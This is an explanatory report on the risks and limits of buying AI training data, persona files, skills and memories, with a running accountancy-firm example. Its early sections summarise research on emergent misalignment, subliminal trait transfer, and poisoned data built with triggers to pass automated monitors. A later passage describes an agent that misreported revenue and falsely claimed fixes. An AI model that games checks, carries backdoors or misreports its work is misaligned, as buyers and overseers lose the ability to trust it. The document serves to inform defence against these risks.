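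A teacher model can pass on a trait just by scoring a student's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student trained on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored them. The student picked up the trait, but the researchers detected no transfer when the judge used a different base model from the student's. A supplier that sells grades or rankings of answers, like those DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude, could therefore also pass on traits.

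### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes on a trait through data that look unrelated to it. Training can also change a model's character without such a teacher. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* recounts that the models encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans, and made sexist remarks. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and, among open-weight models, in a Qwen model for programming. Experts whom the researchers surveyed before publication had not expected the effect.

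This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly well outside the subject of the training. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes controls that help to explain it. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the prompts asked for it and gave a reason, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that a model that repeatedly gives people unsafe code they did not ask for learns to act like someone who would do that. The misaligned models still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

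Other kinds of training have since had similar effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data among the causes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion weights, and with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest rank possible. A very small module can therefore change a model's character broadly. The change need not be harmful. After training on outdated bird names, GPT-4.1 adopted a 19th-century persona.

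The training in these experiments can resemble ordinary work. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on both the insecure-code and the owl studies, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks while Anthropic was training it. The model became more broadly misaligned, and when the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage. A supplier who collects an agent's successful runs without checking how it succeeded could end up with training data that teaches similar cheating.

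For the accountancy firm, the risk would be a dataset of tax returns with invented deductions. The firm might expect training on it to make the model worse at tax, but not think to check whether the model had also become less honest with clients.

### Data that passes a check and still does harm

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed a Claude model to produce training data that would misalign a small research model while passing an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in practice. The Claude model succeeded when given enough attempts.

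The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. It shows what a determined seller might achieve but provides little evidence of how common such data are. But a seller who knew which screening tool a marketplace used could practise against it too, so a label showing that a dataset had passed a scan would offer limited reassurance.

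A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reported that adding clean data can make some poisoned data more effective. In one harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German. After the researchers added clean examples, it answered in German up to 72% of the time when a trigger was present and never without it. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the trigger and stayed about the same under a normal prompt.

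This means a careful buyer can't rely on testing the purchased dataset alone. The firm could train a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and then mix it with its own client records for the real training, but the trial would not show how a model trained on the mixture behaves. Clarke and colleagues also found that unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself, so not every mixture is dangerous, but a firm would often mix purchased tax examples with very similar ones of its own.

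### Provenance and tests of behaviour

Reading a dataset can expose errors, stolen material and crude sabotage, but it cannot show that the data are free of a teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data come from and how developers made them, as well as how the models behave.

The provenance record for a purchased dataset should list the exact model that wrote or graded the examples, its base model, any fine-tuning and its system prompt. The base model matters most for subliminal learning, because transfer was strongest when both models derived from the same one, as they would if the supplier and the firm both used the same version of Qwen. Many developers build on the same few open-weight models, so suppliers and buyers will often share a base model without intending to.

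Such a record is only as reliable as the seller. Oskar Hollinsworth, a FAR.AI engineer who reviewed the owl study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could give a model a malicious goal and publish useful fine-tuning data written by it. Training the same base model on that data might then install the goal. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. An honest seller may also not know that its teacher model has an undesirable trait. Even a complete and truthful record would not reveal the problem then, though it would help trace the cause later.

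The firm also needs to test the model it has trained. The owl study suggests training a second copy for comparison, in the same way but on the ordinary base model's answers to the same prompts. If only the first copy behaves strangely, the teacher is probably the cause. The tests should cover the final mixture of data, use the system prompt the agent will have at work, and include subjects far from tax. It would also help to compare the model's internal activity before and after training, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes as a way to reveal hidden behaviour. This requires an open-weight model.

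Someone who buys a finished model can test its behaviour but usually can't retrain it for comparison, so they depend more on the seller's records. Tests can also miss a backdoor in a model, or in an adapter traded online, if nobody tries the trigger.

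## Personas sold as text files: Claw Mart

Claw Mart is an online shop that sells persona files and skills for OpenClaw agents. A persona file works through written instructions, so it is easier to inspect than a training dataset, which can give a model traits that nobody can find by reading the data. Buyers can read what they have bought, but they can't tell from the text how the file will affect their own agent's behavior.

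### What a buyer receives

Nat Eliason, a writer and hobby programmer, launched Claw Mart in early 2026. He runs it with Felix, an OpenClaw agent he calls the chief executive of his company. In the Bankless podcast interview *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), Eliason said the most common complaint from new owners of OpenClaw agents was that they didn't know what to do with the agents. A ready-made persona would save them the days or weeks of trial and error that someone else had already gone through.

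ClawKit's *clawmart* reproduces a skill that Eliason published for sellers. It lists a persona package's contents as SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and supporting documents. A skill package contains a SKILL.md file. Listings are free or cost at least $3, and Eliason gave $50 or $100 as an example price for a complete content marketer. Sellers pay $20 a month and keep 90% of each sale, minus payment fees.

AIToolly's *Claw Mart* (2026), a directory entry, repeats the shop's promises that the personas are "battle-tested", take minutes to install and require only a single payment. The featured personas include an engineer named Forge, a content marketer named Teagan, and Felix itself, advertised as an "AI CEO" that can run an entire business. Buyers get a set-up guide with the files, and an agent can fetch its owner's purchases directly from the shop. The entry gives no test results for any persona.

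AIToolly says the products are more than prompt templates because many combine several agents, tools and procedures. Eliason told Bankless that they are "just markdown files", meaning plain text with simple formatting marks. He estimated that 1% to 2% of purchases lead to angry complaints from people who expected something more sophisticated. He defends the files as records of a process someone has already refined. That defence is reasonable for a checklist, which works for anyone who follows it, but a character is harder to write down.

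Felix's own files show what such text can contain. In an interview with the newsletter The Next New Thing, Felix, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that every rule in its MEMORY.md followed a mistake. For example, it had wrongly told a client three times that a problem was fixed. Eliason then added a mandatory checklist that ended with a real test, and Felix wrote that it had followed the checklist with a later client. Every night Felix also reviews the day's sessions and makes one improvement to its files. It has therefore learned much of its behavior without any change to its model's weights. But Felix also wrote that it had misreported the company's revenue three nights in a row, so its account of its own progress is weak evidence.

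Other shops sell similar packages. Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Marketplace* also takes 10% of each sale and promises a security review of every listing, which matters because packages can be malicious. AI Agent Store lets people preview each file before they download it.

### How a persona file works

OpenClaw places SOUL.md in the system prompt at the start of a session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) reproduces the default file, which has four sections. "Core Truths" tells the agent to have opinions and to skip filler such as "Great question!" "Boundaries" tells it to keep private things private and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. "Vibe" describes its tone, and "Continuity" explains that it starts each session fresh and that its files are its memory.

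The file doesn't change the model's weights, so if the owner deletes it and starts a new session with no other trace of the persona, the model behaves as it did before. While the file is loaded, the model's training and the other text in the context can weaken the file's effect.

Under its default start-up instructions, an OpenClaw agent reads SOUL.md, then a file about its user, then its notes from today and yesterday. It reads MEMORY.md only in direct chats with its owner, because that file may contain private information. If the accountancy firm bought a persona whose rule about querying doubtful deductions was in MEMORY.md, the agent would not, by default, load that rule in a group chat with a client. The firm should therefore check both the wording of each important rule and which file contains it.

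### Different personas on a social network

Wilson and colleagues tested persona files on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of the agents had specially written SOUL.md files but were otherwise set up like a control agent, which had the default file. All five used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives questions and phrases of disagreement as a percentage of the number of sentences.

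| Persona | Words per post or comment | Questions | Phrases of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, which speaks rarely | 9.3 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Mirror, which adapts to others | 84.3 | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Default file | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Contrarian, which challenges consensus | 122.1 | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Explainer, which gives full answers | 261.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% |

Explainer's posts and comments were 28 times as long as Oracle's. Changing the agents' operating rules and memory settings had much less effect on length, with averages of 66 to 93 words. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file influenced behaviour most.

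This shows that a model will follow instructions about style for a week in a busy public setting. However, much of the behavior the researchers measured was written into the files. Oracle's file includes instructions to prefer one sentence to a paragraph and to ask no questions, so its low scores are more a sign that it followed instructions than that it had a character of its own. The count of disagreements was also crude because it included words such as "but" and "actually". The study had only one agent per persona, so it couldn't measure how much two copies of Contrarian would have differed.

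Four other agents used the same default SOUL.md with different models, and their posts and comments differed widely in length. They averaged 96 words with GPT 5.4, 144 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, 191 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 216 with Claude Opus 4.7. Wilson and colleagues did not try the four special personas on other models, so it is unclear whether Contrarian would be as contrary on Claude.

### The same persona on three models

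The accountancy firm cares more about what its agent does than how much it writes. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent's decisions stay the same when its owner changes the model. They describe an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ is the persona and memory, and P is the task's instructions and format. They kept Σ and P fixed and changed M.

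The persona described a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, explains its refusals, documents its reasoning and does not give in to pressure. The memory recorded three invented episodes in which the agent resisted pressure to cut corners. In one, it declined a manager's request to skip a verification step.

Kang and colleagues took their test scenarios from PACT, a benchmark of how well workplace assistants follow rules under pressure, using one from each of 12 regulated fields. They tested each scenario under four conditions: no pressure, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule was not legitimate. They also used two versions of the instructions, one of which explicitly demanded compliance, for a total of 96 test items.

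In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a scenario with several options, and finally challenged its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

The agents ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in four set-ups. The first included the persona and memory, and the second repeated the first in a fresh session to measure ordinary variation. The third left both texts out. The fourth added a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity had not. Three models, four set-ups, 96 items and five repetitions of each item made 5,760 runs.

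The table shows how often the final choice followed the rules. The GLM and DeepSeek figures without the files come from subtracting the reported effects.

| Model | Without persona and memory | With them | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 |
| Gemma | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 |

Only the effect on Gemma was statistically significant. With the same persona and memory, compliance differed by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma, by 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, and by 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek. Starting a fresh session on the same model changed the rate by up to 0.8 points, so the 0.7-point difference was within the normal variation between sessions.

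With the files, the gap between the most and least compliant of the three agents grew slightly, from 2.8 points to 3.3, and Gemma moved from last place to first. If the files had carried the character, the agents should have become more alike. Kang and colleagues suggest that the files can carry an identity between some compatible pairs of models, such as GLM and DeepSeek. A simpler explanation is that these two were already similar, since they were about 0.7 points apart with or without the files, which had no clear effect on either. They may also have broken the rules in different scenarios, which would not show in an average.

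The judge rated the agents' stated commitment to the rules at 4 or 5 in every run, with or without the persona. Yet with the persona installed, the agents' final choice broke the rules in 2.9% of runs on Gemma, 5.5% on DeepSeek and 6.2% on GLM. A buyer who installs a persona and asks the agent whether it will follow company policy will therefore learn almost nothing. The note about an unchanged identity made no clear difference on any model.

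The files helped Gemma most, by 10.0 points, when someone attacked the rule's legitimacy. Kang and colleagues suggest that the memories of resisting pressure may have helped, but they did not test the persona and the memory separately.

These conclusions have several limits. The task instructions already contained the rules, so the models complied more than 90% of the time without the persona, and GLM could have gained only about 6 points. A persona that asked for something the instructions didn't mention might have had more effect. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They tested one general-purpose persona on three open-weight models, and the agents picked options from a list instead of carrying out work. The judge couldn't classify 80 runs, 60 of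 them from GLM.

Still, the accountancy firm could copy the method. It could write a few dozen cases with doubtful deductions, have a simulated client push back, and run each case several times on the model it plans to use, with and without the purchased persona. The runs without it are essential because the model may already question doubtful deductions on its own, which would make even a useless persona look good.

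### When memory outweighs the persona

A buyer may install a persona in an agent that has worked for months and has its own memories. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, tested what happens when persona and memory come from different agents. They simulated 50 agents, all running on the same Qwen model, that talked to one another on three social platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

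They saved copies of the agents at intervals, swapped either their memories or their personas, and gave the copies 40 tasks outside the simulated world. They combined 105 measures of behaviour into a scale on which 0 was the average of the ordinary population and 1 was the authoritarian agent at its most extreme.

| Persona | Memory | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
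| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues say both exchanges moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor. By the averages in the table, an authoritarian memory moved an ordinary agent 59% of the way and an authoritarian persona moved it 53%. The two influences are not fully separate, because an agent with an authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memory, so copying that memory also copies some of the persona's outlook.

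The researchers then swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, one authoritarian and one ordinary, kept their personas the same, and restarted the simulated world. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting by then. After receiving its memory and history, the ordinary agent took no actions in 24 hours, compared with 49 without the swap. It still wrote 45 notes about what it was doing, all worded more like the authoritarian agent's notes than its own. The authoritarian agent, given the ordinary agent's memory and history, took four actions instead of none, and all 43 of its notes were worded more like the ordinary agent's.

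The inherited silence may simply be the model continuing a long record of doing nothing. A swap between two active agents is more informative. One of them sent 53 messages to particular agents in its unchanged version and 1,148 after it received the other's memory and history. Of the 1,148, 37% went to the donor's former regular contacts. One of those contacts, which the researchers had not altered, stopped writing to its old partner and began writing to the agent that now had the partner's memory.

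When the researchers swapped only the personas of these two agents, activity changed about as much as it had with memory and history. But the balance between private messages and public posts moved only 13% of the way towards the donor's, compared with 93% for memory and history. These are rough averages from six altered agents, all in one world and on one model. Nobody has tested memory without the conversation history in a running world, so it is unclear whether memory or history had more influence there.

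These findings are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, whose agents had no history from another agent that could weaken their new personas. They suggest that a Claw Mart persona will work better in a new workspace than in an agent with months of notes. A package includes a starting MEMORY.md but not the seller's conversation history, and the buyer's agent will soon add notes of its own. The firm should therefore repeat its tests after a few months, even if it hasn't changed SOUL.md or the model. How well the memories survive a change of model depends partly on their format.

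### What "the same agent" can mean

Kang and colleagues count an agent as the same if changing its model alters its decisions no more than restarting it does. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, instead define sameness by records and authority. They describe a persistent agent as an identity record, a memory that includes unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies, and they treat the model, computer and chat service as replaceable. They use "identity" only in this functional sense and make no claim about consciousness or personhood.

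Their definition requires more than matching files, because two copies of an agent on different servers can have the same name and memories, but only one can have the authority to continue as the original. Zhao and Zhao therefore propose that an owner moving an agent first stop the old copy and block it from acting, then save and check its records, load them in the new place, and let the new copy start work only after further checks.

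The researchers moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory and 22 past task numbers survived. In a supervised series of tests, five test agents carried a simple arithmetic task from Codex to another system, Muse, and back, and all succeeded on the first attempt. In another test, the researchers killed the process handling the task. A replacement process finished the task once, and the system rejected a late reply meant for the earlier attempt.

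These tests show that an agent's records and unfinished work can survive a move. Zhao and Zhao treat behaviour as a separate question and do not claim that it stays the same. If Eliason moved Felix from Claude to another model and it became less careful with clients, it would still be Felix by their definition, but it might not be by the standard of Kang and colleagues.

Someone who buys the Felix persona gets a new agent, which Zhao and Zhao would call a descendant, with its own identity, private memory and owner. It shares some text with the original Felix but has no authority over the original's accounts or clients. Only tests could show whether it behaves similarly.

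Both definitions matter to the accountancy firm when it changes the model behind its tax agent. The firm can use behavioural tests to check whether the agent still queries doubtful deductions, and the records to identify which copy is responsible for each return. It must stop the old copy before starting the new one, or both could file the same return.

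## Skills and memories written by one model and used by another

Besides a persona, the accountancy firm wants to buy know-how, such as a tested procedure for preparing a tax return, and perhaps facts that another agent has collected. Both can be plain text, but text that helps the model that wrote it may help another model less, or make that model perform worse.

### From an agent's runs to a written skill

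People still write most good skills by hand, but researchers have built several systems that write them from an agent's own experience. *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first has an agent attempt a set of tasks without a skill. A model then explains why each failed run went wrong and what each successful run did well, and the system groups similar explanations. It also pairs each failure with the most similar success. If the two tasks are of the same type, the model notes what the agent did in the successful run but not in the failed one. For a tax agent, that might be checking the total against the client's ledger.

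Another step turns these findings into a skill with a description of the task, procedures to follow and mistakes to avoid. Because a new instruction can also break something that used to work, the system runs the agent on separate tasks with and without the skill and calculates

net effect = (failures repaired − successes broken) / number of tasks

A skill that fixed eight failures in 50 tasks but caused three new ones would have a net effect of +10 percentage points. The system revises the skill over several rounds and keeps the best version, but discards it if the gain is too small. Later versions are often worse. By the eighth round, the newest version lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the system used the same tasks to choose the best version. On new tasks, the skills improved accuracy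 in 50 of 80 combinations of model and test, made no difference in 25 and reduced it in five.

In those 80 tests, each model used a skill based on its own runs. A buyer's model will often be a different one.

### A good skill that made a smaller model worse

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave weaker models skills that already worked for a strong model. One of these skills was Anthropic's public spreadsheet skill. They tested it on 200 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real requests from online forums, and then adapted it for each weaker model. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

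| Model | No skill | Original skill | Skill adapted for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 59.0% | 67.5% | not attempted |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |

The original skill helped gpt-5.4 and gpt-4.1-mini but lowered gpt-5.4-mini's score by 8.5 points. Across three benchmarks and four weaker models, the original skills did more harm than good in six of eight model-benchmark combinations. On data analysis, for example, the score of the small model Qwen3.5-2B fell from 19.3% to 7.3%.

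Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, found the same problem with instructions written by human experts. The experts' skill for ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.6% to 91.8% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1% to 56.7%. A seller who tests a skill only on a leading model therefore can't promise that it will help customers who use a cheaper one.

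Lan and colleagues attribute the problem to steps that a strong model takes without being told. The spreadsheet skill tells the agent to recalculate formulas after editing and to fix any errors. In the examples they give, gpt-5.4 also reopened the saved file and looked at the cells it had changed. In one run, gpt-4.1-mini ran the recalculation script and treated its report of zero errors as the check, although the workbook had no formulas.

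This explains why a weaker model gains little from a skill, but not why it would do worse than with no skill. The changes made during adaptation suggest one possible reason. The original skill always required Excel formulas instead of calculated values, while the version adapted for gpt-5.4-mini makes this depend on the user's request. A strong model may follow a request for fixed values despite the general rule, while a weaker one applies the rule anyway. This is a guess, since the researchers did not test individual rules.

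### How the researchers adapted the skill

The adaptation used 20 training tasks. The strong agent attempted each one up to five times, and the researchers dropped any it never solved. The weak agent then attempted the rest with the same skill. A model rewrote the records of both agents as lists of steps, giving each step a general role, such as preparation or checking, and a short specific name. The method aligns the two lists in order, choosing the alignment with the lowest cost, and calculates

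distance = (cost of mismatched pairs + number of unmatched steps) / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the lists. Suppose the strong agent inspects the file, edits it, recalculates, checks the values and saves, while the weak agent only edits, recalculates and saves. Three steps match and two have no partner, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25. Identical lists have a distance of 0.

One model looks for differences that recur across tasks, such as a missing check or steps in the wrong order, and recommends changes. Another model edits the skill. The weak agent, whose model weights never change, tries again with the new version, for up to six rounds. Results on 30 other tasks determine which version is kept.

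The version for gpt-5.4-mini drops 63 lines from the original and adds 79. It requires the agent to work out exactly which cells a request covers before editing. After saving, the agent must reopen the file, check specified cells and repair any mistakes before it delivers the workbook.

The adapted skills beat both the original skill and no skill in all eight combinations, though sometimes only slightly. On questions about old US Treasury bulletins, gpt-4.1-mini scored 17.1% without a skill and 18.6% with the adapted one, a difference of one correct answer out of 70. On spreadsheets, gpt-5.4-mini scored 12 points higher with the adapted skill than with the original, but the original had lowered its score by 8.5 points, so the gain over no skill was about 3.5 points.

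The adapted skills also helped gpt-5.4, which scored 76.5% with the version for gpt-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the version for gpt-5.4-mini. The method therefore improved the skill in general, as well as making it suit a weaker model. It did not narrow the gap between gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4, which still scored about 30 points higher when both used the same adapted skill.

The distance measure only partly supports the explanation about missing steps. The original skill cut gpt-5.4-mini's distance from gpt-5.4 from 0.227 to 0.111, but the smaller model's score fell. An agent can evidently follow much the same steps as a stronger one and still carry them out badly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly fixes procedural failures and can do little about an ability the model lacks. The method also needs a strong agent that can already solve some of the tasks, which a seller would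 usually have but a buyer might not.

### Skills tested on many models

Ma and colleagues tested more transfers. They took skills based on the runs of six models and gave each skill to the other five models on four benchmarks, for a total of 120 pairings. The skill did no harm in 70% of the pairings and raised accuracy by more than five points in 42%, but in the remaining 30% the receiving model did worse than with no skill. The 70% includes cases where the system had already rejected the skill and the test used no skill instead. Each pairing used 100 tasks, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

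Yang and colleagues also trained skills directly on the receiving models, so we can calculate recovered lift, as for PorTAL's adapters. They tuned a spreadsheet skill on GPT-5.4 and gave it to two smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 36.1% to 45.5%, compared with 47.5% for a skill tuned on that model, so the transfer recovered 82% of the gain. GPT-5.4-nano rose from 23.5% to only 26.5%, compared with 42.5% for a skill of its own, so the transfer recovered 16%. With a mathematics skill, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 25% of the gain, while GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better with the transferred skill than with its own.

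The software around the model also affects how well a skill transfers. A spreadsheet skill tuned for GPT-5.5 in Codex raised the same model's score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly more than a skill tuned in Claude Code did. A mathematics skill moved from Codex to Claude Code raised the score by only 1.6 points, compared with 15.7 points for one tuned in Claude Code.

### Which models write the most useful skills

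Several studies found that weaker models can be better sources of skills than the strongest model available. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the most useful ALFWorld skills came on average from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model that is far from the strongest at those tasks. The most useful skills for ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, came on average from GPT-5.4-Nano.

Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, found that the answer depended on the task. Their system keeps a growing set of notes on an agent's failures and successful strategies, uses the notes to propose changes to a skill, and accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate tasks. On mathematics, a skill from the small model Qwen-3.5-4B raised the much larger Gemma-4-31B from 33.9% to 73.1%. Gemma's own skill raised it only to 56.7%. Spreadsheets were different:

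| Model using the skill | No skill | Skill from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

The small model's spreadsheet skill was the least useful for every model and cut Gemini's score by almost two thirds. Tang and colleagues traced this to the skill's workarounds for the small model's weaknesses. For instance, the skill recommended single-line Python commands, which helped the small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. It also required repeated diagnostic steps, which could use up the limited actions Gemini had per task.

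A model can also write a skill that it cannot use well itself. The small model wrote instructions for searching long documents, but using them lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, because it stopped following them and went back to its usual way of reading. The same instructions raised Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9%.

In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) compared skills based on different models' work records. Other models reached 73.1% accuracy using skills based on several models' records, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% using skills based on a single model's. Among the single-model skills, those based on weaker models' records worked better, and the researchers suggest that imperfect attempts are more instructive. However, according to the paper, separate models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the skills, so the weaker models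 supplied the experience but did not necessarily write the text.

*Work2Skill* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its system writes skills from recordings of the screen, mouse and keyboard as people use a computer. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills from the same recordings of 64 tasks, and each then did the tasks with both sets. GPT-5.5 scored 74.7 out of 100 without a skill, 75.8 with Qwen's and 85.3 with its own. Qwen scored 24.3 without a skill, 34.1 with its own and 36.7 with GPT-5.5's. Both models did better with the stronger model's skills, although Qwen scored only 2.6 points higher with them than with its own.

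No study has tested why the results differ, but they may differ because a good skill needs both informative experience and a capable writer. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, each skill came from the source model's own attempts, and a weaker model makes more mistakes to learn from. Gemini, for example, solved every ALFWorld validation task before the process began, so the system never wrote an ALFWorld skill for it. In *Work2Skill*, both writers studied the same successful human recordings, so neither could benefit from having failed more often, and the ability to interpret and explain the recordings would have mattered more.

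The type of task may matter too. A lesson about how to approach a mathematics problem can help any model, while a lesson a model writes about avoiding its own programming errors may not. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a strong and a weak writer the same records, some from strong models and some from weak ones. Until then, a buyer can't judge a skill by the reputation of the model that wrote it.

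These experiments also do not test whether an agent can tell when to use a skill. Ma and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and *Work2Skill* all placed the skill's text directly in the prompt, whereas an agent normally sees only a short description of each skill and has to decide when to open it. A purchased skill can therefore fail because the buyer's model does not recognise that it applies.

### Memories in four formats

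Skills record how to do something, while much of an agent's memory records what happened. If the accountancy firm replaces its model, the new one has to use the client facts the old one saved. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with 48 invented work histories and 160 questions about each. The names and answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from its training.

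They stored each history in four formats. The first was the complete transcript. The second was the transcript split into passages, from which a search retrieved the eight most relevant to each question. For the third, a model summarised the history in notes of up to 128 kibibytes, choosing what to keep and how to word it. For the fourth, a model filled in records with a fixed structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday".

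Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models of similar size, each wrote notes and records, then answered questions using either its own or the other model's. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Format | Model answering | From its own memory | From the other model's memory | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
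| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

The scores depended mostly on which model wrote the notes. Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and less than 38% with Llama's. In an earlier check with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space. A firm switching from Llama to Qwen would therefore do better to have Qwen write new notes, while a firm switching from Qwen to Llama could keep its old ones.

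The fixed records hardly changed, but the test suited them. Goyal and Ray designed the records' structure around the kinds of event in their invented histories, and the models looked up records differently from how they read notes. Real work also produces facts that fit none of the fields. A tax agent's records might have fields for a client's income and filing date but none for the client's worry about an old dispute with a former business partner.

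Both models did better with the complete transcript than with notes, scoring 71.2% for Llama and about 91% for Qwen. All the histories fit in the models' context windows, but years of client correspondence might not, and rereading everything for each question is slow and expensive.

### Which predictions failed

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray fixed four predictions and required each effect to exceed five percentage points. The two that failed were that notes would lose value, on average, when a different model read them, and that they would lose more than fixed records did. The gain in one direction offset the loss in the other, and the estimated penalties were slightly negative, at −1.47 and −1.51 points. The study therefore shows that the direction of transfer can matter a great deal, at least for this pair of models, but not that notes usually lose value when the model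 changes.

The other two predictions held. Repairing notes using the original history worked better than using the notes alone, by 8.9 points. The other prediction concerned searchable memories, which use an embedding model to convert each passage into a list of numbers so that a system can search by meaning. When the researchers upgraded this model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points if they converted every passage again, but by 5.0 if they converted only half. The system gave no error because the old and new lists were the same length, even though their numbers had different meanings. A buyer could cause the same problem by adding a purchased memory to an existing one without converting both with the same embedding model.

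### Where the information was lost and how to recover it

To find out where the notes failed, the researchers measured how much it helped to supply first the correct note for a question and then the original event. The notes fell about 58 points short of the best achievable accuracy. About 47 of those points, or 80%, were lost because the model that wrote them had left out or damaged information, and fewer than four were lost by failing to find the right note. Rewriting notes in the new model's style did not help, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the main problem.

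The searchable passages themselves lost almost nothing, but the search often failed to retrieve the right one, which caused 81% of the shortfall. Goyal and Ray used a simple search method, so a better one might have eliminated much of the shortfall.

Rephrasing notes can't restore a fact they omit. In all 48 histories, a model that had only the old notes failed to reach 90% of the accuracy of freshly written notes. Given the original histories, Qwen reached that target in 34 of 48, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it in none, because every attempt hit its output length limit.

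### What a seller should specify

A seller should name the models they tested a skill on and give each model's score with and without it. For the accountancy firm, a table with three cheap models would be more useful than one impressive result from an expensive model. The seller should also report how many tasks the skill fixed and how many it broke, because a small average gain could hide a new error in returns the agent used to get right. The seller should test again if the agent's software changes.

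The test tasks need to match the buyer's work. Belikova and colleagues developed one skill for handling PDF files from project managers' work and another from data scientists' work. The skills improved performance in their own roles by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but swapping them reduced performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A skill developed on corporate accounts could also make an agent worse at personal tax returns. Skills transfer better to new cases within the same kind of work. When *Work2Skill* changed details such as the destination and date of a flight booking, its skills still raised average scores by 3.9 to 8.6 points.

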